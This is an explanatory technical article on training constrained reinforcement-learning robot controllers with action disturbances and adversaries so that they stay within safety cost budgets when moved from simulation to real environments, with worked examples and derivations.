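# Training reinforcement learning agents with action disturbances so that they transfer safely to new environments

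## Why a trained agent can become unsafe in a new environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers have used it to make controllers for walking robots, robot hands and racing drones. They usually train the agent in a simulator or laboratory before moving it to the environment where it will be used, because trial and error is safer and cheaper in a simulator than on a real street. The two environments never match exactly, so an agent that was safe in the first may fall over, hit someone or damage itself in the second. One remedy is to disturb the agent's actions during training, so that it learns to cope when its body and surroundings respond a little differently than usual.

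### Rewards, costs and budgets

At each time step the agent observes a state s, which for a walking robot might hold the joint angles, the joint speeds and the tilt of the body. It picks an action a, such as a target position for each joint. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r(s, a), which is high when the agent does what its designers want. The dynamics, P, are the rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state; mass, friction and motor strength all enter the problem through P. A policy π is the agent's own rule for choosing actions from states. Training searches for a policy with a high expected discounted return:

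V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

Designers could build safety into the reward by subtracting points for each collision, but then they have to guess how many metres of progress one collision is worth. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, c, d, γ): the sets of states and actions, the dynamics, the reward, a cost function c that registers unsafe events, a cost budget d, and the discount factor. If C(π) is the expected sum of discounted costs, the problem is to

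maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A policy counts as safe if it meets the constraint, which limits only its average cost per episode. With a budget of 10, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 100 in the tenth still qualifies.

Most training methods look for rewards and do not handle constraints directly, so a standard step (the Lagrangian relaxation) turns the constraint into a price:

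max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

If a policy's cost exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and the inner minimisation can raise λ without limit, which makes the policy's objective value arbitrarily low. If the cost is below the budget, the minimising λ is zero and the objective is just the reward. In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which it raises when measured cost is above the budget and lowers when it is below. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this adjustment as gradient ascent on the constraint term. Because λ falls whenever cost is below the budget, the algorithm gives the agent no incentive to keep a safety margin.

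### What differs between the two environments

Transfer means applying what an agent learned in one environment to another. The agent trains in a source environment, where safety violations do no harm, and people then use it in a target environment, where they do. They may use the agent unchanged, which researchers call zero-shot transfer, or let it keep learning in the target environment.

In robotics, the source environment is usually a simulator, which can't capture everything about the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) describes how simulators differ from real robots and their surroundings. If an engineer misjudges a mass or a friction coefficient, the trained policy overshoots or undershoots. Other errors come from simplifications in the model itself. Simulators mostly treat bodies as rigid and contacts as points or small springs, while real materials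 deform, stick and slip. Simulated motors often deliver torque instantly and in proportion to the command, but real motors lag and have dead zones and play in the gears. Few simulators model the battery, even though its voltage drops under load and reduces the available torque just when a robot accelerates hard. Wear and temperature also change all of these properties over the robot's life.

Even small, ordinary errors in a simulation can make a policy fail in the real world. The benchmark *SO-101 Bench* (2026) runs general-purpose robot-arm policies on the same tasks in simulation and on a real arm. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. *SO-101 Bench* attributes much of the real failure on bin tasks to the plastic bin, which was far lighter than its simulated copy and easier to knock away.

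A small mismatch can also grow. Each action changes the next state, and the next state determines the next action, so the robot drifts into situations that it rarely or never met in training. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes quadrotors that completed a track of narrow gaps in simulation but failed on it in the real world. The simulated and real states showed no significant difference after the first gap, but the drones still failed at the second or third. The paper suggests that the policy's internal memory of past observations had diverged even though the drone was nearly where it should have been.

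Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, and the distinction matters for everything that follows. The first is the difference between the simulated and the real environment; for dynamics, it is the average divergence between the next states that the simulator predicts and those that occur. The second is the difference in one policy's expected return between the two. Nobody can remove the reality gap. A policy can still perform well if it tolerates the difference, and that tolerance is what robust training tries to produce. (Their performance gap counts return only. A policy could show no gap at all by this measure and still break its cost budget.)

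### Why ordinary training gives fragile policies

V(π) and C(π) are both averages under one particular P, the simulator's. If two policies score equally in the simulator but one would fail on a floor with 10% less friction, ordinary training does not favor the more robust one.

Training can favour policies that exploit the simulator's errors, because it compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest score. Aljalbout and colleagues warn of policies that do well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and unusual edge cases in the software. Improving the simulator's average accuracy may not prevent this. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that simulates the physics of a four-legged robot, trained policies in it and tested them in a conventional physics model. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the network on data from that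 physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced failing policies. The simulators that Singh trained from scratch produced only policies that fell or stood still. Their training data came from a recording of 10,000 time steps with no falls, so these networks had no examples of falling to learn from. The audit covered one robot on flat ground and included no tests on real hardware.

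Training under a cost constraint can leave an agent with no safety margin. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy with the highest possible return exceeds the cost budget d, then every best policy within the budget has a cost of exactly d. As an invented example, suppose the budget is 10 and the best safy policy has a cost of 6 and a return of 50, while the unconstrained optimum has a cost of 110 and a return of 100. Mixing in just under 4% of the unconstrained policy's behaviour would raise the average cost to 10, still within the budget, and the return to about 52, so the first policy could not have been the best safe one.

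The proof applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes a search over all stationary policies. Neural networks trained by gradient steps often stop short of the limit, as Fan and colleagues note, and may keep some slack by accident. But such a method leaves less slack as it gets better at its stated task.

A policy whose expected cost equals its safety budget can become unsafe if the simulator is even slightly wrong. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. From the start state, the agent moves either to a state that yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step for ever, or to one that yields neither. In the simulator, action 1 leads to the rewarding state with probability ½ + ε and action 2 with probability ½. The budget equals the expected cost of action 1 in the simulator, so training picks action 1, which earns more reward.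 In the real environment both probabilities are higher by ε, so action 1 exceeds the budget and only action 2 is safe. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the budget is 4.95 and the real cost of action 1 is 5.4. The same problem occurs for any positive ε up to ¼. Domain randomisation (varying the simulator's physical parameters during training) can fail here too, because the simulated environments can all err in the same direction.

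As and colleagues also bound the damage in general. The real cost is at most the simulated cost plus

γL/(1 − γ) × the average discrepancy in dynamics,

where L measures how sharply the expected future cost changes from one state to a neighbouring one, and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. Two things make the bound loose. One is a long horizon: at γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. The other is terrain where a small displacement matters a great deal, such as the edge of a staircase.

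Training with a smaller budget does not always solve this problem. When As and colleagues tried it on a remote-controlled race car, with simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0, the cost on the real car fell but stayed above the limit. This was partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met a budget of zero even in simulation.

### Lower reward, broken constraints and unsafe learning

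At its mildest, a bad transfer makes the agent worse at its job. Every policy in *SO-101 Bench* succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. When only one of two paired episodes succeeded, it was the simulated one in 57 cases and the real one in 10.

Breaking the safety constraint is a separate failure, and reward gives little warning of it. As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for the race car and for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, then tested them on the real machines, with five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs can collide with each other. Policies trained with domain randomisation stayed within the cost budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. On the Go1, they lost about as much reward as policies from SPiDR,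 the study's own method, which stayed within budget by adding a cost wherever simulated predictions disagree, so reward alone would barely have distinguished the two. On the car, the randomised policies also often overshot the target. Policies from RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed their commands in about 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues suspect this was because RAMU trained only on the nominal dynamics, meaning those of the simulator before any variation, but they did not test this.

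The remaining failure occurs when the agent keeps learning in the target environment. It learns by trying actions, and its mistakes there have real consequences. An agent can cause a great deal of harm while learning an excellent, safe policy, so safety should be measured by the total harm over the whole of learning. Zubia and colleagues aim to keep this phase safe when the dynamics are unknown.

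An early experiment measured the cost an agent incurs on arrival in a new environment and the cost it incurs while learning. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to travel down a cluttered hallway, with a reward for moving forward and a cost for touching an obstacle. Each robot saw through a 50-by-50-pixel depth camera. The robot called Point controlled its heading and speed directly, while Doggo had four legs and had to learn to walk. The obstacles were walls in the source environment, poles in one target environment, and simulated people in the other. The people moved according to recordings of human motion. Knight and Achiam used the Lagrangian method in all three environments, with a cost limit of 0.01 per step, which is 10 over a full episode of 1,000 steps.

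| Robot and target | Trained from scratch in target: return | Cost | Zero-shot from walls: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1000 |
| Point, people | 1040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

In three of the four cases, the transferred robot had a cost under 10 and a return close to that of a robot trained in the new environment. In the fourth, the Point robot among the poles kept about 70% of the return, but its cost rose from 0.4 to 1,000. Knight and Achiam do not discuss that figure, though they mention that a transferred agent can get stuck trying to pass between poles. A robot touching a pole at each of 1,000 steps would accumulate that cost.

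The transferred Doggo agents then continued learning among the poles and the people. They accumulated much less cost in the target environment than agents trained there from scratch, and reached comparable returns. The constraint was necessary to keep costs low, because agents that maximised reward alone had average costs in the hundreds per episode.

The robots' bodies stayed the same, and only the obstacles changed. Knight and Achiam preferred this kind of change because they thought reinforcement learning might cope better with a new layout than with new physics. They attributed most of their success to the similarity between the two environments, and left to later work how to ensure that the agent satisfies the constraint as that similarity varies.

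## How disturbances are added to actions during training

If a real robot is heavier than the simulated one or has weaker motors, the same command produces a different movement, much as a changed command would in simulation. Action disturbances imitate this during training. The agent picks an action, the training program changes it, and the environment responds to the changed action.

The action carried out can also literally differ from the one the policy chose. In *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) list noisy actuators, limited power and actuator failure as causes, and give a medical example in which a patient forgets a dose or takes too much.

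### Four methods and their formulas

For a small robot like those Zubia and colleagues train, an action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle and one for steering. The agent chooses an action a, and the motors receive an action u. In ordinary training, u = a.

The simplest disturbance is random noise. Zubia and colleagues blend it into the action:

u = (1 − α)a + αξ, where ξ is random noise from a normal distribution.

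The disturbance strength α runs from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1, where the agent has no influence. If the noise has mean zero and α is 0.29, a throttle command of 0.8 reaches the motors as 0.57 on average, with jitter that changes at every step. The blend therefore weakens the agent's commands as well as adding noise to them, and the weakening may do as much as the noise to prepare the agent for a heavier body.

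Random noise seldom strikes at the worst moment. A second policy, the adversary, can learn which disturbance does the most harm in each state. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two ways to give it influence. In the probabilistic action-robust decision process, or PR-MDP, the adversary's action b sometimes replaces the agent's outright:

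u = a with probability 1 − α, and u = b with probability α.

The program makes this draw afresh at every step. The value of an agent's policy π is then its return against the adversary π̄ that hurts it most,

V_α(π) = min over π̄ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

and training looks for the π with the highest V_α. For the PR-MDP, this is mathematically the same as preparing for the worst member of a family of altered dynamics and rewards.

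In the noisy action-robust decision process, or NR-MDP, the adversary acts at every step but controls only a share of the action:

u = (1 − α)a + αb.

The definition of value stays the same. The NR-MDP requires a weighted average of two actions to be a valid action, so it works for continuous actions such as throttle and torque but not for discrete choices such as turning left or right.

Suppose α is 0.1, the agent commands a throttle of 0.8 and the adversary commands full reverse, −1. Under the PR-MDP, the motors receive 0.8 in nine steps out of ten on average, and −1 in the rest. Under the NR-MDP, they receive 0.62 at every step. Both average 0.62, but the PR-MDP's disturbances are large and occasional, while the NR-MDP's are small and constant. Tessler and colleagues liken the PR-MDP to someone suddenly pushing the robot, and the NR-MDP to a constant force or a change in the robot's weight.

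The entropy bonus works differently, because it leaves the chosen action alone and makes the policy itself more random. Zubia and colleagues add this term to the reward:

α log(1/π(a|s)).

The term is large when the agent picks an action that its policy made unlikely. Without the factor α, the term's average is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. An agent that collects the bonus has to do well while acting somewhat at random, so it tends to avoid situations in which only one precise action works.

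In this formula α is a weight on the reward and can exceed 1. Zubia and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10, so an α of 0.1 means something quite different for entropy than for noise or an adversary. The agent also controls where it behaves randomly. If one of its four possible moves leads off a cliff, it can rule out that move and spread its choices over the other three. This lowers its entropy from log 4 to log 3 and reduces its reward at that step by only 0.29α. The agent can't rule out the fatal move when the disturbance comes from outside its policy, so its only protection is to stay away from the cliff.

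### Observation noise, outside forces and exploration

Researchers also disturb other parts of the problem, such as the agent's observations. An observation disturbance changes the sensor readings, so the agent picks a sensible action for the wrong state, and the motors then execute that action exactly. Training with these disturbances teaches the agent to rely less on its sensors, but not to cope with weak motors.

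Other methods apply a physical force to the robot's body. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart while an adversary pushed the pole sideways. The controller can move only the cart, so an adversary that acted through the controller's commands could not push the pole directly. Action disturbances can do only what the robot's own motors can do. This limits the harm they cause in training, but it also leaves out some real hazards, such as a knock to a part of the body that no motor drives. Zubia and colleagues considered observation noise and outside forces, but chose action disturbances because these consistently gave the best results in their preliminary benchmarks.

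Exploration noise is the easiest to confuse with an action disturbance, because it also changes the executed action. Many algorithms add it so that the agent tries actions it would not otherwise try. The two differ in how the algorithm estimates future rewards. After each step, the algorithm computes a learning target by adding the reward just received to an estimate of the rewards to come. With exploration noise, this estimate is computed as if the agent will follow its own policy exactly from the next step on, whereas with an action disturbance it includes the effect of continued disturbances. An agent that explores beside a cliff may therefore fall off hundreds of times in training and still give the path along the edge the highest value, because its estimates leave out future exploration noise.

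### A worked example: the route beside a ledge

In an invented example, an agent crossing a grid loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall. The short route passes through five cells beside a ledge. The safe route stays away from the ledge but takes four more steps. In ordinary training, the agent learns to take the short route because its moves always succeed, so it can pass the ledge without falling.

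Now train it in a PR-MDP. Liu and colleagues give the equation for the best achievable value in each state, here with α in place of their ρ:

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over b of Q(s, b),

where Q(s, a) is the value of executing a in state s and continuing from there. Beside the ledge, the adversary's most harmful action is always to push the agent off. Let F_k be the expected cost of falling when k ledge cells remain. With probability α the agent falls at once, and otherwise it moves on to the next cell:

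F_k = 100α + (1 − α)F_{k−1}, with F₀ = 0.

For five cells, F₅ = 100(1 − (1 − α)⁵). The safe route is better once F₅ exceeds 4, the penalty for the extra steps. This happens when (1 − α)⁵ drops below 0.96, which means α is above about 0.8%.

If the disturbance is instead a uniformly random move in one of four directions, only a quarter of the disturbances lead off the ledge, so the fall probability per cell is α/4. The safe route then becomes better once α exceeds about 3.3%.

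| α | Expected fall cost on the short route, adversary | Expected fall cost on the short route, random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 22.6 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 41.0 | 11.9 |

An agent can therefore learn the same behavior from random noise as from an adversary, but here the noise must be about four times as strong. The difference would be larger in a problem with many possible actions and only one dangerous one.

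The calculation ignores discounting and the steps that an agent saves when a fall ends the episode. It also assumes that every disturbance either causes a fall or has no effect. But a random step backwards would keep the agent beside the ledge for longer, a step away from the ledge would lengthen the trip, and disturbances would also delay an agent on the safe route. For routes of about a dozen steps, and for α near the two thresholds, these corrections are mostly smaller than one step.

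Liu and colleagues trained with a disturbance strength of 0.2 on a similar problem, the cliff-walking task, in which a player crosses a grid of 4 by 12 cells with a cliff along ten of them. The player loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for a fall, which also returns the player to the start. If the disturbance always steps towards the cliff, a player who walks along the edge would pass all ten cells in only 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). The edge is therefore a poor route at that strength, though it is the best route for a player whose moves always succeed.

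### The training loop of Action-Robust DDPG

A grid has few enough states and actions that a table can store one value for each state-action pair. Robots have continuous states and actions, so Tessler and colleagues adapted a neural-network method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Ordinary DDPG has two networks. The actor, μ(s), outputs one action for each state, and the critic, Q(s, u), estimates the return from executing u in state s and continuing with the current policy.

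Action-Robust DDPG adds a third network, the adversary μ̄(s), to DDPG's actor and critic. The critic now estimates the return, Q, when both the actor and the adversary continue to influence the actions. Both can share one critic because training adjusts the actor to raise Q and the adversary to lower it.

1. The actor and the adversary each propose an action for the current state. The program combines them, by a random draw for the PR-MDP or by blending for the NR-MDP, adds exploration noise and executes the result.
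2. The program stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch of past steps from the buffer and adjusts the actor slightly to raise Q.
4. It adjusts the critic to bring its estimates closer to the learning target.
5. After N actor updates, it draws another batch and adjusts the adversary once, to lower Q.
6. It moves a set of slowly changing copies of the networks a little towards the current versions. The learning target uses these copies, which keeps it from shifting too fast.

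The learning target y contains the disturbance. If s′ is the next state, then

PR-MDP: y = r + γ[(1 − α)Q(s′, μ(s′)) + αQ(s′, μ̄(s′))]

NR-MDP: y = r + γQ(s′, (1 − α)μ(s′) + αμ̄(s′)).

The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between Q(s, u) and y. In the PR-MDP, y averages over both possible results of the random draw, so the program does not need to repeat the draw for the next state. The exploration noise from step 1 affects the executed action u but does not appear in y.

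Tessler and colleagues derive one gradient for each player. If θ stands for the actor's weights and θ̄ for the adversary's, the gradients of the expected return are

actor: (1 − α) E[∇_θ μ(s) ∇_u Q(s, u)]

adversary: α E[∇_θ̄ μ̄(s) ∇_u Q(s, u)].

In each formula, ∇_u Q gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the return, and the other factor converts that into a change in network weights. The actor moves along its gradient, while the adversary moves against its own. The multipliers 1 − α and α reflect how much each player influences the action and act much like separate learning rates. At α = 0.1, the adversary's multiplier is a ninth of the actor's.

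The two processes differ in where the program evaluates ∇_u Q. In the NR-MDP, it evaluates the gradient at the blended action for both players, so the actor's update depends directly on the adversary's current move. In the PR-MDP, it uses each player's own action. The actor then improves its move as if no disturbance could occur at this step, and it learns about the adversary only through Q, which includes future disturbances. In the ledge example, an agent beside the ledge walks on, and the danger is reflected earlier, in a low value for the whole route.

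The loop approximates a table-based procedure that Tessler and colleagues prove correct for the PR-MDP. That procedure finds the agent's best response to the current adversary, moves the adversary a small step towards its most harmful response, and repeats. A neural network cannot compute an exact best response, so the loop uses N actor updates instead. Making many adversary updates for each actor update is also valid in theory for the PR-MDP, but it gave worse results in practice, perhaps because the actor received fewer updates in the same training time.

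The loop is only a heuristic for the NR-MDP, even with perfect networks, because the best policy may have to be random and the actor outputs a single action. Tessler and colleagues show this with a problem that has one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward of u². If α is 0.1 and the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. If the agent instead picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't predict the sign of the action, so its best choice is 0 and the agent receives 0.9² = 0.81.

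Tessler and colleagues also ran a version in which the actor alone controlled the robot during training, while the learning targets and updates still included the adversary. This tests whether the benefit comes from experiencing disturbances or from planning for them. For the NR-MDP, planning for disturbances brought most of the improvement, and executing them added only a little stability. The PR-MDP needed both, plausibly because a full replacement takes the robot to states it would otherwise never visit, and the critic has no data about those states unless the replacements happen during training.

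### When the adversary maximises cost

Training against an adversary that minimises reward may be a poor way to teach an agent safety. If the ledge problem recorded a fall only as a safety cost and left the reward unchanged, the adversary would gain nothing by pushing the agent off. It would do better to slow the agent by pushing it backwards, and the agent would learn to hurry along the ledge.

Zubia and colleagues therefore change the adversary's objective. They train the agent in an NR-MDP, where it maximises its reward while keeping its expected cost within the budget d, and the adversary maximises the expected cost. One way to write the loop for these objectives starts by giving each signal its own critic, Q_r for reward and Q_c for cost. Both learn from the blended action. The target for the cost critic is

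y_c = c + γQ_c(s′, (1 − α)μ(s′) + αμ̄(s′)).

The updates then become:

- the actor moves to raise Q_r − λQ_c;
- the adversary moves to raise Q_c;
- the program adjusts λ, the price on cost, as in ordinary constrained training.

The adversary no longer uses the reward critic, so one player's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss. A move can raise both the agent's reward and the adversary's cost. The convergence proof for the PR-MDP relies on the game being zero-sum, so it doesn't apply here.

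The main benefit of training with a cost-maximising adversary is a safety margin. Ordinary constrained training can leave no room for errors in the simulator, because the highest-scoring policy within the budget often uses all of it. With the adversary, the agent has to stay within the budget while its actions are disturbed. If it does so against the worst adversary, it also stays within the budget in the undisturbed source environment. For an agent that always picks one action per state, this is because the adversary could copy that action, which would amount to no disturbance, so its most harmful choice must cost at least as much. Random noise doesn't provide this guarantee, and neither does an adversary that has learned poorly.

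The ledge example shows how a budget for falls differs from a penalty per fall. Suppose the budget is 0.05 falls per trip and, for simplicity, the adversary takes over with probability α, as in the PR-MDP. The short route exceeds the budget when 1 − (1 − α)⁵ is greater than 0.05, which happens once α is above about 1%. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the detour, so above it an agent has to take the safe route even if it is forty steps longer. An agent penalized 100 per fall would instead weigh the forty steps against the risk.

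### Choosing the disturbance strength

Zubia and colleagues expect a larger α to make a policy safe over a wider range of dynamics. However, no general formula converts an expected error in mass or friction into a value of α, and they note that theory gives an explicit relation only in special cases. They compared six values between 0.06 and 0.35 for both random noise and the adversary.

Tessler and colleagues tuned their settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They tried α values from 0.01 to 0.2, several values of N from 2 to 20, and three kinds of exploration, with five training runs for each combination. They then removed the adversary and tested each policy for 100 episodes on robots with body masses not used in training. For the PR-MDP, they chose α = 0.1 and N = 10. They call this α cautious because a larger one gives the adversary more control. The NR-MDP was harder to tune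 because small changes in the settings could change performance radically, and for it they chose α = 0.1 with one actor update per adversary update. They kept these settings for all their other simulated robots.

They count it as an advantage that training requires the designer to supply only α, while other robust methods need a list or distribution of possible dynamics. However, they chose α by testing on altered masses, so the tuning used some knowledge of the likely changes. A designer with no idea how the target environment might differ would have little basis for choosing an α of 0.1 over 0.3.

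Tessler and colleagues mention that the strength could also vary from state to state. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) presents a table-based method, related to the PR-MDP, in which the chance of losing control depends on the state. A designer who knew that a robot's wheels slip mainly on wet floors could concentrate the disturbances there.

α sets the amount of disturbance and also limits the adversary. An adversary with its own physical force can raise the controller's cost by pushing harder, which Lee and Lee argue destabilises training. They therefore train the adversary on the ratio of the controller's cost to the squared force, so pushing harder benefits the adversary only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. With action disturbances, α fixes the adversary's share of control in advance. This is simpler, but a badly chosen α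 is not corrected during training.

If α is too large, the task can become impossible. In an NR-MDP with actions between −1 and 1, an agent at full power contributes 1 − α and an opposing adversary subtracts up to α, which leaves at least 1 − 2α. Against the worst opposition, the agent keeps 80% of its power at α = 0.1, 30% at 0.35, and none at 0.5. A robot that needs half its motor power to hold itself up can't learn to stand against such an adversary once α passes 0.25.

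Learning in a PR-MDP becomes difficult when several takeovers in a row are likely. If a balancing robot falls after five consecutive takeovers, it will fall in about 1% of 1,000-step episodes at α = 0.1 and in about 97% at α = 0.35. At the higher value, the agent gets almost the same poor result whatever it does, so it has little to learn from.

Even moderate values of α can hurt performance on a delicate task. Tessler and colleagues found that their PR-MDP agent did worse than ordinary DDPG at balancing a pole on a cart. They suggest that the adversary was too strong for that task or that settings tuned on Hopper did not suit it. Lee and Lee later trained both versions on their own pole-balancing task at α = 0.1, and both controlled the undisturbed pole far less accurately than ordinary DDPG.

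Under a cost constraint, too large an α can also produce an agent that does nothing. As α rises, every route past an obstacle incurs more cost under attack, and λ rises too. Eventually the only policy within the budget may be to stay put. The risk is greatest in the set-up of Zubia and colleagues, where the source environment has no task to reward, so staying idle would be optimal even without disturbances. They therefore reward movement with a bonus equal to the expected distance between the agent's current and next states, measured on selected features. A high enough λ will still outweigh this bonus.

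Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that is safe under all the required changes. They propose either accepting the most cautious policy that training can find or searching for the largest range of changes for which a safe policy exists. They also point out that a robot with a harmless action available, such as standing still, can always meet its constraint, but this holds only if the robot can actually stand still. In an NR-MDP with α = 0.35, an agent that commands zero throttle can still move, because the adversary supplies up to 0.35. To stay in place against a full push, the agent has to command about 0.54 in the opposite direction.

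Training fails when the entropy bonus has too large a weight, because the reward for acting randomly outweighs all other rewards. In experiments by Zubia and colleagues, agents with an entropy weight of 0.1 or more did not learn a usable policy.

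## What the mathematics says about disturbed actions and changed dynamics

Disturbing an agent's actions prepares it for new physics only if the new physics affects the robot as some disturbance would. Tessler and colleagues liken extra weight to an adversary that pushes against the robot. The comparison is easiest to check on a point mass, an idealised robot with mass but no size.

### A point mass that gets heavier or lighter

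The point mass moves along a straight track. Its motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, and in the simulator a command u produces an acceleration of u, in suitable units. Suppose the real point mass is 1.5 times as heavy as the simulated one. The same force then accelerates it two thirds as much, so the command u has the effect that 2u/3 had in the simulator.

An NR-MDP adversary can reproduce this exactly. If it always plays the opposite action, b = −a, the motor receives

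u = (1 − α)a − αa = (1 − 2α)a,

which equals 2a/3 when α = 1/6. For a robot m times as heavy as the simulated one, the matching strength is α = (m − 1)/(2m). An extra 10% of mass needs an α of about 0.045 and a doubled mass needs 0.25. The α of 0.1 that Tessler and colleagues chose corresponds to 25% extra mass.

The worst adversary lowers the return at least as much as the one that plays −a. So if the reward depends only on how the point mass moves, the policy's return on the heavier robot is at least its NR-MDP value. Milder adversaries reproduce all the masses in between, so an α of 1/6 covers every robot from 1 to 1.5 times the simulated mass. By the same reasoning, if the adversary maximises cost, the heavier robot's expected cost is at most the expected cost under the worst adversary.

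The argument assumes that the adversary can work out the agent's action a, which it can do if the policy always picks the same action in a given state, but not if the policy is random. Suppose the reward is the square of the acceleration and the agent plays 1 or −1 with equal probability. At α = 1/6 the adversary's best choice is 0, which leaves a reward of (5/6)² ≈ 0.69. On the heavier robot the accelerations are ±2/3 and the reward is only 0.44, so the guarantee fails.

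Action disturbances cannot fully reproduce the dynamics of a robot lighter than the simulated one. If the real point mass is half as heavy as the simulated one, the command a has the same effect as 2a in the simulator. At full throttle this is a command of 2, which no disturbance can produce because a blend of two commands between −1 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1. A designer can avoid the problem by simulating the lightest robot that might occur.

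The table applies the same calculation to other changes, with α = 1/6.

| Change on the real robot | Equivalent simulator command | Adversary's action b | When b is a valid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the mass | 2a/3 | −a | always |
| Half the mass | 2a | 7a | a between −1/7 and 1/7 |
| Constant headwind of 0.1 | a − 0.1 | a − 0.6 | a at least −0.4 |
| Slow motor that delivers 5/6 of the new command and 1/6 of the last one | 5a/6 + (last command)/6 | the last command | always |
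| Sideways slip | none | none | never |

Modelling the slow motor requires an adversary that remembers the last command, whereas the adversary in an NR-MDP responds only to the current state. But once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision problem, in which memory brings no advantage. The worst adversary without memory therefore does at least as much harm as one that repeats the last command.

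### Matched and unmatched uncertainty

Control theorists have names for the difference between the heavier robot and the sideways slip. They write the change in the state as

f(s) + B(u + w) + v,

where f(s) is what happens without any command and B converts commands into motion. The term w is matched uncertainty: it enters through the same channel as the command, so a controller that knew w could cancel it by commanding u − w. The term v is unmatched uncertainty, an effect that no command produces and none can directly cancel.

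For the heavier point mass, w is −a/3. For the one with half the mass, w is a, so this change is matched as well, but the total command, 2a, can exceed the motor's range. An action disturbance can therefore imitate a change in physics only if some command acts in the same direction as the change and the motor is strong enough.

Sideways slip fails the first test on a wheeled robot with throttle and steering, because an icy floor lets the body slide sideways but no command pushes it that way. Training with action disturbances may still help, because an agent that has learned to keep its distance from a ledge will survive a small slip in any direction. This benefit is a side effect, though, and the argument for the heavier point mass doesn't guarantee it.

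Whether a change is matched depends on where the robot has motors. A robot arm with a motor at every joint can reproduce the effect of any change in the mass of its links by changing its torques, if the motors are strong enough. A walking robot has no motor between its body and the ground, so some of these changes are unmatched for it.

In pole-balancing, whether a change is matched also depends on which property changes. If the hinge has no friction, a heavier pole only changes the force needed to move the cart in a given way, so a change of mass is matched. A longer pole tips more slowly for the same cart motion. No force on the cart in the simulator can reproduce both the cart's motion and the slower tipping, so a change of length is unmatched.

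### The dynamics that a PR-MDP covers

Tessler and colleagues prove that solving a PR-MDP is the same as solving a robust decision process, in which the agent prepares for the worst dynamics in an uncertainty set. The set is

{(1 − α)P + αP^π : π any policy},

where P^π gives the next-state probabilities when π picks the action. The reward changes in the same way, to (1 − α)r + αr^π. A designer who sets α has therefore also chosen an uncertainty set.

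The formula puts two conditions on the dynamics in the set. Every transition that the simulator produces must keep at least a fraction 1 − α of its probability, and the remaining probability can go only to states that some action reaches in one step. A floor on which the robot slips into a neighbouring cell in 5% of its moves meets both conditions if α is at least 0.05.

A robot that is consistently heavier, even by 1%, falls outside the set of dynamics that keep the original transition with probability at least 1 − α. In a simulator without randomness, a given state and command always lead to the same next state. The heavier robot ends up in a slightly different state every time, so the probability of the original transition drops from 1 to 0, and no α below 1 brings the heavier robot into the set.

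The PR-MDP accounts for how often the outcome changes but not how far it moves. Liu and colleagues point out that the disturbed policy lies within a total variation distance of α from the intended one. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By this measure, a robot 1% heavier and one ten times heavier are both at the maximum distance of 1 from a deterministic simulator.

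A PR-MDP adversary can still imitate extra mass on average. If it reverses the command in one step out of six, the average command is 2a/3, which matches the effective command on the robot with 1.5 times the mass. Over 100 steps at a constant command, the point mass gains two thirds of its usual speed on average, with a standard deviation of about 11% of that gain. The imitation is fairly good for slow movements but poor for manoeuvres that take only a few steps. The equivalence theorem therefore does not cover tests of PR-MDP agents on heavier robots, and good results in those tests need another explanation, such as this averaging.

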